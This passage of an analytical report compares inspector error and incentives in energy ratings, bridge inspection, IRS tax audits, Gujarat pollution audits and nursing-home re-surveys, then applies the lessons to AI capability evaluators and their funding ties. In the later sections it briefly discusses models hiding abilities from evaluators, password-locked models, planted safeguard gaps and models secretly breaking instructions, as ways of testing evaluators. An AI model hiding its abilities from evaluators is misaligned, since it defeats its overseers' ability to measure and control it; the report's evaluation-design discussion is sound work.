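### Repeat certificates for 1.6 million homes

*Quantifying the Measurement Error on England and Wales EPC Ratings* (Crawley et al., 2019) estimated the error from a much larger sample, 1.6 million homes that had exactly two certificates. Between certificates, 48% stayed in the same band, 33% moved up and 19% moved down. Many of the rises could be real, because owners insulate lofts and replace boilers. Such improvements very rarely lower a score, so the researchers attributed falls entirely to error and assumed that errors were equally likely in either direction.

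If each score has an error with standard deviation σ, and the two errors are independent, then

standard deviation of the difference between two scores = √2 × σ

σ, inferred from the size of the falls, was 8.0 points for homes scoring 35, 5.6 for homes scoring 61 and 2.4 for homes scoring 85. A mistake about the boiler affects the score more in a draughty house because the boiler has to supply more heat.

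These figures include the effects of changes in the software and the official method between the two certificates, as well as differences between assessors. But the error for a typical home is close to the roughly 5 points that the mystery shopping implies, and those assessments all took place within about three months. Differences between assessors may therefore account for most of the error, though 29 homes are too few to be sure.

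Two assessments can also produce similar scores from different inputs, because errors can cancel out. In *EPC Accuracy Research Project*, Few, Godoy Shimizu and colleagues (2026) had experts re-survey homes in detail and compare their inputs with those behind the existing certificates. Only four of the homes had no assessor errors. On average, the errors changed predicted heating energy by only about 4% to 6%, partly because they cancelled out. In one home, the experts made four changes that raised the score and four that lowered it, for a net change of 1.5 points.

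### Building codes and federal housing inspections

There is much less evidence on building-code and housing inspectors. No published study appears to have sent several code inspectors to the same building and compared their findings.

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development inspects subsidised housing on a scale of 0 to 100, with a pass mark of 60. In 2019, the US Government Accountability Office criticised how the department selected, trained and monitored its inspectors. It also criticised the department for ignoring sampling error, which arises because inspectors look at only some of a property's apartments. These criticisms are good reason to expect inconsistent results near the pass mark, but they don't show how much two inspectors' scores would differ at the same property.

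The closest evidence comes from new homes in England and Wales, where an energy assessment is part of showing that a building meets the regulations. Few and colleagues compared these assessments with later ones made when the homes were sold. Of almost 60,000 homes rated B when new, almost 40,000 dropped to C.

New homes are unlikely to have deteriorated that much. The first assessor works from the builder's plans and specifications. The second usually doesn't have them and must enter standard assumptions, which are often worse than what the builder installed. For example, double glazing from the period could not get the top rating without product information. Among B-rated homes where both assessments used the simplified method, only about 20% dropped to C. So most of the drop for new homes probably came from the change of method and the missing documents, rather than from a stricter second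 assessor. Few and colleagues also suggest that the first assessor may have a motive to be generous, because the home has to comply with the regulations.

### How a cut-off magnifies disagreement

US rules class a bridge as in poor condition if its deck, superstructure or substructure is rated 4 or below. The rating also affects whether a repair project qualifies for federal money. If each inspector has the same probability *p* of failing a particular bridge, then

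chance that two inspectors reach opposite verdicts = 2 × p × (1 − p)

This is highest, at 50%, when a bridge is equally likely to pass or fail.

Suppose each inspector gives the correct rating 60% of the time, one point too low 20% of the time and one point too high 20% of the time. The standard deviation is then about 0.6 points, near the low end of what FHWA found. A bridge whose true rating is 4 fails unless the inspector rates it too high, so *p* is 0.8 and two inspectors disagree 32% of the time. The same goes for a bridge whose true rating is 5, where *p* is 0.2. Bridges further from the line always get the same verdict. Two regions with 1,000 bridges each could then have very different records:

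| | Few bridges near the line | Many bridges near the line |
|---|---|---|
| Bridges with a true rating of 4 or 5 | 100 | 800 |
| Bridges that two inspectors rate differently | 560 | 560 |
| Bridges on which they reach opposite verdicts | 32 | 256 |

The inspectors are equally consistent in both regions, but in the second they reach opposite verdicts eight times as often.

Two of FHWA's real decks show the same effect. One had a reference rating of 4. Ratings from 17 inspectors would have failed it and ratings from 31 would have passed it, so two inspectors picked at random would have reached opposite verdicts 47% of the time. The other deck had a reference rating of 7. Two inspectors would have rated it differently about 45% of the time, but nobody rated it below 6, so they would always have agreed that it passed.

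A capability threshold in an AI developer's safety policy can magnify small differences between evaluators in the same way. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, several in a row could be so close to the threshold that the verdict depends on who evaluates them.

Cut-offs also affect what people do with the ratings. Landlords in England and Wales generally can't let a home rated below E. Crawley and colleagues estimate that a home that truly belongs in band E has a 13% chance of being rated lower. A landlord whose home is rated below E can pay for another assessment. If a home just below the cut-off has a 40% chance of passing each time, three independent assessments give it a 78% chance of passing at least once.

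Among homes that first scored 40, the number of second certificates jumps at exactly the score needed for band D. Some owners probably made just enough improvements to reach it. But Crawley and colleagues think that improvements alone would be unlikely to produce such a sharp jump, and that some assessors may have adjusted their inputs to get a home into band D.

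## Tax examiners: estimating what inspectors miss

FHWA could tell that bridge inspectors missed most weld cracks because its specialists already knew where the cracks were. Tax authorities don't know in advance where the errors are, so when an examiner finds nothing wrong in a return, the file doesn't show whether the return was correct or the examiner missed something.

Detection-controlled estimation compares examiners with one another to try to separate how much tax goes unreported from how much of it examiners find. The economist Jonathan Feinstein set out the method in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (1990) and applied it to US tax audits in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection* (1991). The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) later adopted it. In the IRS's latest full estimate, the method adds about $133 billion a year to the estimated tax that individuals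 fail to report.

### Separating violations from detection

An examiner can correctly report a violation only if the file contains one and the examiner finds it:

chance of a finding = chance of a violation × chance of detecting it

Suppose tax examiners A, B and C receive randomly assigned files and report violations in 30%, 20% and 10% of them, respectively. Their files should have about the same violation rate, so the differences must come from detection. Examiner A catches three times as large a share of the violations as examiner C. But estimating the true violation rate also requires knowing what share A misses.

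| | Detection rate, A | Detection rate, B | Detection rate, C | True violation rate | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misses nothing | 100% | 67% | 33% | 30% | 1.5 |
| A catches 80% | 80% | 53% | 27% | 37.5% | 1.875 |
| A catches half | 50% | 33% | 17% | 60% | 3 |

The multiplier is the true rate divided by the average finding rate, which is 20% here. A tax authority can multiply its findings by the multiplier to estimate all violations, including those its examiners missed.

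To fit such a model, statisticians look for the rates that make the observed results most likely. If *p* is the violation rate and *d* is an examiner's detection rate, then

likelihood of a file with a finding = p × d

likelihood of a file without one = (1 − p) + p × (1 − d) = 1 − p × d

In the second line, 1 − *p* is the probability that a file is honest, and *p* × (1 − *d*) is the probability that it contains a violation the examiner missed. The likelihood of the dataset is the product of these terms over all files. Because *p* and *d* appear only multiplied together, every row of the table fits the data equally well, and so would any true rate from 30% to 100%. More files would make the 3:2:1 ratio between the examiners more certain but would not show which row is right.

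### Feinstein's tax audits

Feinstein used IRS research audits of 2,267 tax returns for 1982 and 3,050 for 1985, from four districts chosen to represent the country. Examiners found understated income on 66% of the 1982 returns and 64% of the 1985 returns, with the samples weighted to match all US taxpayers who filed returns.

In each year, 43 examiners had handled at least 15 of the returns. The share of returns on which they found something ranged from 25% to over 90%. Some of that spread was probably luck. If all 43 had the same true finding rate of 60% and handled only 15 returns each, chance alone would typically spread their results from about 32% to 88%. But examiners with more returns would vary less by chance. Feinstein still found highly significant differences between examiners using a model that also adjusted for the kinds of taxpayer each one had.

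The model also allows for examiners who find only part of the hidden income. If an examiner finds $1,000, the taxpayer may have hidden exactly that much, or may have hidden $2,000, of which the examiner found half, and so on. The likelihood adds up these possibilities, weighting each by how probable it is. One equation predicts how much a taxpayer hides from characteristics such as income, tax rate and business ownership. Another predicts the share an examiner finds, with a separate term for each of the 43 examiners.

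On average, examiners found about half of the hidden income. The multipliers were 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985, with 90% confidence intervals from about 1.6 to 2.4. That means examiners missed between 38% and 58% of it. (One table labels the same margins as standard errors, which would make the intervals considerably wider.)

Other results suggest that the model did not fully separate differences between examiners from differences in the returns they examined. Senior examiners appeared to detect less than junior ones in 1982 (37% compared with 50%) but more in 1985 (52% compared with 34%). Feinstein suggests that senior examiners improved relative to junior ones, but a reversal that large in three years could also come from changes in which returns each group received.

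Feinstein also estimated that examiners were worse at detecting overstated deductions than hidden income, although deductions leave a paper trail. Assuming instead that examiners caught every overstated deduction raised the overall multiplier to 2.01 for 1982 and 2.77 for 1985. A multiplier of 2.77 would mean that examiners missed 64% of evasion.

### A check against outside documents

The IRS already had another way to estimate what its examiners missed. In 1976, it had examiners audit returns without the documents that employers, banks and others send in about people's income, then compared the documents with the audit results. According to the IRS's *Estimation of the Underreporting Tax Gap for Tax Years 2014–2016*, for every dollar of documented but unreported income that the examiners found, they missed another $2.28, which means they found only about 30% of it (1 / 3.28). To correct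 for this, the IRS began multiplying the unreported income that examiners found without such documents, typically by 3.28.

For 1982, Feinstein's method gave an estimate of $47 billion in underpaid tax among people who filed returns, and the IRS's multipliers gave $46.2 billion. Because the two methods worked so differently, their agreement is evidence for the general size of the gap. But Feinstein's margin of error was $7.8 billion either way, so a match within $1 billion was partly luck. Both methods could also have missed income that no document records and no examiner finds.

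### How the IRS uses the method

The tax gap is the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time. The IRS first used detection-controlled estimation to estimate the 2001 tax gap, with four multipliers from about 2.0 to 4.2 for different kinds of income and taxpayer. It has since replaced the multipliers with a simulation. For each audited return, the model predicts the chance that the examiner missed some income and the full amount the taxpayer failed to report. A random draw then determines whether to add missed income to that return. The IRS repeats this ten times, calculates the tax each time and averages the results.

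The IRS still reports what the multipliers would have been. For tax years 2014–2016, adjusting for what examiners missed nearly doubled the estimated tax gap from individuals' underreporting.

| Source of the underreporting | Found by examiners ($ billion a year) | After adjustment ($ billion a year) | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole proprietors, excluding farms | 34 | 80 | 2.3 |
| Partnerships, S corporations, estates and trusts | 6 | 25 | 4.2 |
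| Capital gains | 4 | 18 | 4.5 |
| Tax credits | 38 | 42 | 1.1 |
| All individual underreporting | 145 | 278 | 1.9 |

The estimate depends most on the model for capital gains and partnerships, where examiners found less than a quarter of the estimated total.

*Tax Gap*, a 2024 review of these figures by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the adjustment as an estimate of what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found. IRS officials told GAO they did not know whether the adjustment was too high or too low. They had not studied why examiners missed so much, and the division that does the audits was unfamiliar with the method. The IRS was therefore adding billions of dollars for missed income without using the results to train its examiners.

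The IRS is developing a replacement for detection-controlled estimation, which generally needs each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income. That is harder with a smaller sample, and the IRS has audited only about 4,000 randomly chosen returns a year for this research since tax year 2016, down from about 14,000. *Developing a New Method for Estimating the Underreporting Tax Gap*, a conference presentation by Rosenbaum, Johns and colleagues (2025), describes plans for a "Bayesian shrinkage" model for undetected income and, for the first time, standard errors. Daniel Ho, who ran the restaurant inspection trial in King County, is working on the problem with the IRS, according to the programme for the Tax Policy Center's *15th Annual IRS/TPC Joint Research Conference on Tax Administration* (2025).

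Shrinkage moves extreme results towards the average, especially when they come from few returns. Suppose examiners find something on 60% of returns on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If one examiner finds something on 90% of 15 returns, a simple shrinkage model would estimate that examiner's true rate at about 72%, because much of the excess is probably luck. If this is the best examiner and misses nothing, shrinkage lowers the multiplier from 1.5 (90 / 60) to 1.2 (72 / 60).

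The IRS had promised new tax-gap estimates for autumn 2025 but still had not published them on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. In July 2025, it told GAO that it planned to use the new method in a publication due in summer 2026, according to the recommendations page for GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024). The latest estimates, for tax year 2022, are a total tax gap of $696 billion, of which the IRS expects never to collect $606 billion. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* explains that these estimates still rely on audits of returns from 2014–2016.

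### When the assumptions fail

The three examiners' results, 30%, 20% and 10%, could have come from quite different situations.

| What really happened | True violation rate | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable files, and A misses nothing | 30% | 1.5 |
| Comparable files, and A catches 80% | 37.5% | 1.875 |
| A received the worst files and C the best, and nobody misses anything | 20% | 1 |
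| Comparable files, but A wrongly reports one honest file in eight | 20% | 1 |

In the third row, the examiners are equally good but their files differ. Someone who assumed random assignment would add 50% for missed violations that do not exist. The IRS chooses returns for its research audits at random but does not assign examiners that way. It handles simple problems by post and phone, and sends more complicated returns to office or field examiners. Its model accounts for the type of examiner and the kind of income, but an examiner who gets harder cases for reasons the model doesn't include will still look better or worse than they are.

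Examiners may also look harder when a return seems suspicious. When Feinstein allowed for this in the 1982 data, the estimated detection rates ranged from 40% to 70%, a narrower spread than in the main model. So some of the apparent difference in skill probably came from differences in the returns.

In the fourth row, A finds all the real violations, which are in 20% of the files, and wrongly reports violations in another 10%. B also finds all the real violations, and C finds half. Because A reports the most, the method rates A as the best examiner and counts A's false reports as violations that the others missed. Feinstein assumes in his model that examiners never report evasion that isn't there, which he says "accords with IRS 'folklore'". But tax law has grey areas, and an examiner who interprets them strictly can seem better at detecting evasion without finding any more hidden income.

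The detection rate of the best examiner is the hardest of the three to check. Feinstein's full model estimates it, but only by assuming how hidden income and detection are distributed. Feinstein acknowledges that the assumed distribution of evasion fits the data badly, probably because a few people hide very large amounts. The estimated detection rate of the best examiners ranged from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model. In the three-examiner example, that range would put the true violation rate between 33% and 40%.

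Comparing examiners can't reveal what they all miss. GAO says even the best examiners might not find everything in offshore accounts and complex partnerships. The adjusted tax gap estimate could therefore still be too low in those areas.

### What AI evaluators would need

AI evaluators face the same problem when a model fails a test, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluator may have failed to elicit it. A task the model can do is like a tax violation, and getting the model to do it is like detecting the violation. Low token budgets and weak harnesses lower the detection rate.

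Suppose three teams test identical copies of a model on the same 200 dangerous tasks and get it to complete 60, 40 and 20 of them, the same rates as before (30%, 20% and 10%). If the best team got the model to complete every task it can, the model can do 60 of the tasks. If that team got it to complete only 80% of the tasks it can do, the model can do 75.

IRS officials told GAO that they could not test their estimates of what examiners miss in the field because the IRS cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. AI evaluation teams with identical copies of a model don't have this problem, and they can compare which tasks each team got the model to complete. If the best team got the model to complete 60 tasks, and the second and third teams succeeded on 15 that the best team failed, the model can do at least 75 tasks, and the best team detected at most 80% of its abilities. Red teams can also use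 capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between teams' findings to estimate how many weaknesses none of them found.

However, the teams would have to run the same tasks, or at least tasks drawn at random from the same pool. The best team may also differ by subject. The IRS models different kinds of income separately for a similar reason, but evaluators would need enough tasks in each subject to model it separately.

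False findings are a bigger danger for capability tests than Feinstein's model assumes. A team that counts rule-breaking solutions as successes, or doesn't notice that the answers were in the AI model's training data, would look like the best team and make the other teams' estimated detection rates too low. METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that the treatment of disallowed successes can change a result enormously, so evaluators would need to check successes under one agreed rule before comparing detection rates. Evaluators can check findings more easily than tax examiners can, because they can reread the transcript and run the task again.

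As with tax examiners, comparing evaluation teams can't show how much the best team misses. A model could hide the same ability from every team, or all the teams could lack a technique that someone discovers a year later.

### Planted problems with known answers

Feinstein suggested giving a set of reference cases to outstanding examiners to help establish the true level of evasion. Planted problems can do this more directly, because whoever planted them knows what there is to find. Using a planted weld crack and missing rivet head, FHWA found that bridge inspectors rarely detected such defects, and it didn't have to assume that the best inspector found everything.

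A developer could train a copy of a model to fail certain tasks unless the prompt contains a secret password. If an evaluator without the password reports that the copy can't do those tasks, the evaluator has missed a known ability. To test red teams, a developer could create a gap in a safeguard, for example by making a filter ignore one language. Reviewers who grade transcripts could receive some in which a model secretly breaks its instructions.

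If an evaluator finds 16 of 20 planted problems, its estimated detection rate is 80%. That can replace the assumption about the best examiner:

true rate = finding rate on real cases / detection rate on planted cases = 30% / 80% = 37.5%

The same calculation works for a single evaluator. Examiner C, who reports violations in only 10% of files, would find about 27% of planted violations, and dividing 10% by 27% also gives about 37.5%. Including clean cases would also measure how often evaluators report problems that don't exist.

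Measuring a detection rate precisely takes many planted problems. If 16 of 20 are found, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%. The true rate in the example could then be from 33% to 51%, even before counting the uncertainty in the 30%. If 80 of 100 are found, that range narrows to between 35% and 42%.

The planted problems also have to be about as hard to find as real ones. If an evaluator finds 80% of the planted problems but only 40% of the real ones, the true rate is 75%, twice the estimate. This could easily happen with AI models, because an ability someone has hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than one a model hides by itself. Evaluators might also recognise a planted problem by its style, or search harder if they know one is there. Mixing planted cases with real ones, without telling evaluators which are which, would reduce the extra searching, but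 evaluators could still recognise planted problems by their style.

Evaluators could also get known answers the way the IRS did in its 1976 study, where examiners worked on real returns and documents later showed what they had missed. When someone discovers an ability or weakness in a released model, evaluators could check whether the tests before release had found it. These cases would be real rather than artificial, but they would be limited to what somebody eventually found. The IRS had the same difficulty, because it could use the documents to measure only how well examiners found income that somebody else had reported.

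## Pollution auditors and nursing-home inspectors: blind re-inspection and who pays

Feinstein's model assumes that tax examiners report the violations they find. An inspector whose income depends on the inspected firm may have a reason to hide them. In a blind re-inspection, a second inspector checks the same site without knowing the first one's result, which can reveal violations that the first inspector missed or hid.

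### How factories in Gujarat bought clean reports

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air emissions and waste water, and sent the results to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

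The low price of audits suggested that the safeguards were failing. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the area, cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a different system at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 factories to the new system, and the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors.

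Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random. A central pool paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the repeat measurements got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

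Checking one reading in five can strongly deter auditors from falsifying results. If an auditor falsified results at ten factories, each with a 20% chance of a repeat visit, the chance that checkers would visit at least one of them was 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

### Readings just below the legal limit

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also repeated measurements at a sample of factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors in the old system had reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, but the repeat measurements found only 19% in that range. The auditors had reported 7% of factories above the limit, while the repeat measurements found 59%.

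The auditors' reports were therefore consistent but wrong. A regulator who saw only their readings would have found much less variation than there was.

Across all the pollutants, the new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to repeat measurements | 56% | 62% |
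| Excess in auditors' reports | 29 points | 5 points |

Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors reported airborne particle levels just below the limit at 39% of factories, while repeat measurements found levels in that range at 14%.

Part of the gap could exist even if auditors reported honestly. Factories knew when the auditor was coming but not when the checkers were, so some may have turned on their pollution controls only for the audit. But audits under the new system were also scheduled in advance, so advance notice can't explain why the gap was so much smaller there.

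About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system. The drop was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be chance. This pattern fits the way the regulator punished violations, which gave the dirtiest factories the most to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

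The size of the fall depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the fall to 0.11 standard deviations, though Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

### Why the experiment can't show which part worked

Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment measured only the combined effect. Duflo and colleagues considered their sample too small to test each part separately.

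The parts may also depend on one another. If nobody checked their work, auditors could pocket higher pay or pass some of it back to the factory. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat measurements. The old fee would not have covered the cost of the readings, even with random assignment.

Weaker evidence suggests that accuracy pay and repeat measurements may each have had an effect of their own. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, interrupting a downward trend. However, the researchers had also shown auditors how accurate their first-year readings were, which could have caused some of the rise. Late in the experiment, auditing firms that had recently had a reading checked by a repeat measurement reported more accurately at factories in the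 old system.

A regulator that copied only the central payment, for example, would have no good reason to expect an 80% fall in false reports.

### Federal re-surveys of US nursing homes

State agencies inspect US nursing homes under contract with the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), so the homes don't choose their inspectors. Federal inspectors then repeat a small number of the inspections. In California, which had about 1,300 homes, they repeated 49 inspections in six years.

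GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2008) analysed 976 of these re-surveys from fiscal years 2002 to 2007. In about 15% of them, federal inspectors concluded that the state team had missed at least one problem that had harmed a resident or put residents at immediate risk of death or serious injury. In about 70%, the state team had missed a less serious problem. The most commonly missed problems concerned basic care, such as nutrition and the prevention of pressure sores.

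Chance could explain some of the wide differences between states. In nine states, federal inspectors found missed serious problems in at least a quarter of re-surveys, and in seven others they found none. New Mexico, South Carolina, South Dakota and Wyoming had the highest rate, 33%, but for three of them that was four re-surveys out of 12. A state with the national miss rate would have about an 8% chance of at least four misses in 12 re-surveys and a 15% chance of none. With 50 states, several would end up at each extreme by luck. Federal offices also didn't choose homes at random, so GAO warns against applying the rates to all inspections.

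States vary even more in how many problems they report. GAO's *Nursing Homes* (2005) found that inspectors cited serious problems at about 6% of homes in one state and 54% in another. Homes in the first state might be safer, or its inspectors might be more lenient. Five large states had reported a significant fall in serious problems, but in 8% to 33% of re-surveys there, federal inspectors found serious problems that state teams had missed. The fall in citations was therefore poor evidence that care had improved.

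### What delay and method do to the comparison

A nursing home can change between two inspections. For example, a resident may develop a pressure sore after the state team leaves, or may move in after the visit. CMS therefore shortened the permitted gap from two months to 30 working days, but not all of its regional offices complied. In 2007, the average gap was 15 working days in the Boston region and 39 in the New York region.

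GAO's data give some idea of how misleading a simple comparison can be. GAO read the federal inspectors' comments on each of the 71 cases in which both teams cited the same problem but only the federal team rated it serious.

| Federal inspectors' explanation | Cases |
|---|---|
| The state's rating was too low | 27 |
| The state's rating was right at the time | 22 |
| No comment, or unclear | 22 |

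The state team had made a mistake in 55% of the 49 cases with a clear explanation. Counting every difference as a state error would have nearly doubled the states' apparent number of mistakes.

Two teams can also disagree because they examine different residents. From 2003, CMS required federal teams to examine at least half of the residents in the state's sample. The share of re-surveys meeting that standard rose from 13% the year before to 78% from 2003 to 2007. Federal and state teams also did similar amounts of work, about 13 inspector-days per home in 2007.

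The share of re-surveys with a missed lower-level problem rose from 55% in 2002 to 74% in 2007. Some of that rise may have come from the better comparison, since it is easier to say that the state should have found a problem when both teams have examined the same resident.

The re-surveys are also one-sided. GAO's rates count what the state teams missed but not what the federal teams missed, so they don't measure how often the two disagreed. The federal team does its own inspection before comparing results, but it isn't blind when it decides whether the state was at fault, because by then it knows which team found what.

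CMS also has a cheaper check, in which federal inspectors watch a state team at work. CMS used this check about four times as often as it repeated an inspection, but found far fewer faults with it. Wyoming's teams had missed serious problems in a third of repeat inspections, but in 18 observed inspections they never got a poor rating for investigating problems or deciding what to cite. People may work more carefully when someone is watching. The observers may also have been lenient, since the federal office covering Wyoming gave only one poor rating in 140 for deciding what to cite.

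### Telling judgment from incentives

Inspectors' findings can differ because they see or interpret things differently, or because they have different incentives to report what they see. Calibration addresses only the first cause. Suppose two auditors visit comparable factories and report that the following shares of readings are over the limit.

| | Factory pays | Central pool pays |
|---|---|---|
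| Auditor A | 10% | 30% |
| Auditor B | 20% | 40% |

The 10-point difference between the auditors comes from judgment, because it stays the same whoever pays. The 20-point difference between the columns comes from incentives. If A and B trained together while factories were paying, they might both end up at 15%, in perfect agreement but still about 20 points too low.

The Gujarat experiment offers a real version of this comparison, because some audit firms worked in both systems at once. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new system. The factories there were, if anything, cleaner, and a firm doesn't forget how to measure pollution when it visits a different client. Incentives are the most likely explanation. (A stricter comparison, which subtracts the repeat measurements from the same firms' readings, points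 the same way but is too imprecise to rule out chance.)

The nursing-home evidence points more towards judgment, though less clearly. GAO lists confusion about the definition of "actual harm" and a shortage of experienced inspectors among the likely causes of missed problems. In an earlier review of 76 state inspections at homes with a history of harming residents, GAO found that 39% described problems that inspectors should have classed as actual harm but had rated lower. Those inspectors had recorded the evidence, so training in how to classify it might help. It would not help if they understood the definition but were reluctant to apply it, and a re-survey can't show which was the case.

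Errors that favour whoever has influence over the inspector and cluster just within a limit can be a sign that incentives caused them, since honest mistakes may fall on either side. But inspectors who share a misunderstanding can also all err in one direction, so the surest test is to change the incentive and see whether the findings change.

### Who chooses, pays and admits AI evaluators

AI developers usually choose their outside evaluators, as OpenAI did for its pilot, and decide what those evaluators can see, but they don't always pay them. METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations and individuals, and also receives money from UK AISI and a small amount from a contract with the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers, but uses "significant free tokens" from the companies. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised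 commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

Epoch AI also relies on donors. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker with close links to effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and many of its members prioritize catastrophic risks from AI.

For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR tested the most capable internal models at four companies. When it released the report, METR explained that it had first written a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence that METR would publish. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) says that only the researchers working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's answers, and that everyone else at METR knows the model by an animal codename.

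Under METR's arrangements, unlike Gujarat's old system, the company being tested doesn't pay a fee, but it can still decline to invite the evaluator back. The audits developers have promised under the White House accord will be closer to Gujarat's old system, because each developer will hire its own auditor.

Government evaluators don't need developers' money, but they answer to politicians. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said officials had been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News'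 *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't compare its latest findings with anyone else's.

### The dispute over evaluators' ties

Critics of the nonprofit evaluators object to their personal connections as well as their funding. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

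Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

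In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. Bak-Coleman argues that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust a similar arrangement in the oil or tobacco industry.

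The Forum has a published standard for independence, AEF-1. It requires that the developer being tested has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator discloses possible conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in it:

- **Past and future jobs.** The standard asks whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or a direct competitor. One person on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, but the correct answer to that question was still "no". The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous four years.
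- **Competitors.** The standard doesn't expressly bar a rival developer from controlling an evaluator, though the evaluator must disclose a rival's shareholding. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. The public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over it.

METR's own test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would have materially less trust in the assessment, which is stricter than asking about current jobs. METR disclosed the job discussions itself, on the page that Bak-Coleman cites. Readers can use a disclosure like this to discount a finding, but they can't work out from it how large the discount should be.

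Evaluators and developers also defend the movement of staff. METR's founder, Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that judging developers' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for those developers. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit. Banning such ties might therefore make evaluators more independent but less able to find problems.

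The criticisms imply biases in different directions. Someone who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be reassuring. Someone whose funders believe that AI could cause a catastrophe may have a reason to be alarming, and an evaluator that a rival partly owns may have a reason to be harsh. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't consistently fit any one of these biases, since METR accepted the company's risk ratings but criticised its evidence.

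### Does funding change the findings?

There is good evidence from other fields that who pays for an evaluation can affect its result. Bak-Coleman links to a review by Cochrane, a network that summarises medical research, which found that manufacturers' own studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions more often than other studies did. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The Gujarat experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect because it assigned factories to the new system at random. But that system changed how auditors were chosen and checked as well as how they were paid, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of funding.

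The critics have shown that AI evaluators have ties, but not that those ties changed their findings. Published evaluations can't easily settle the question, because evaluators with different funders usually also test different things with different access. Even if a donor-funded evaluator and one hired by the developer answered the same question about the same model, their results could differ because the evaluators made different judgments. Showing an effect of funding would require many such pairs, or the same evaluators working under both arrangements.

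Concern for their reputations might keep AI evaluators honest even when developers choose them, because there are few evaluators and each one's reports attract close attention. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have more reason to protect their reputations, but they note that this has not reliably kept standards high in the US, where a few large firms dominate auditing and credit ratings. They also suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. That would suit work like METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, and someone other than the developer could still choose the evaluator.

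## A re-testing programme for AI evaluators

Several AI evaluators have to test the same model independently before anyone can tell how much their results differ, whether because of funding or methods. The past year's guidance and laws mostly aim to improve each evaluator's own work instead.

### Current guidance and laws

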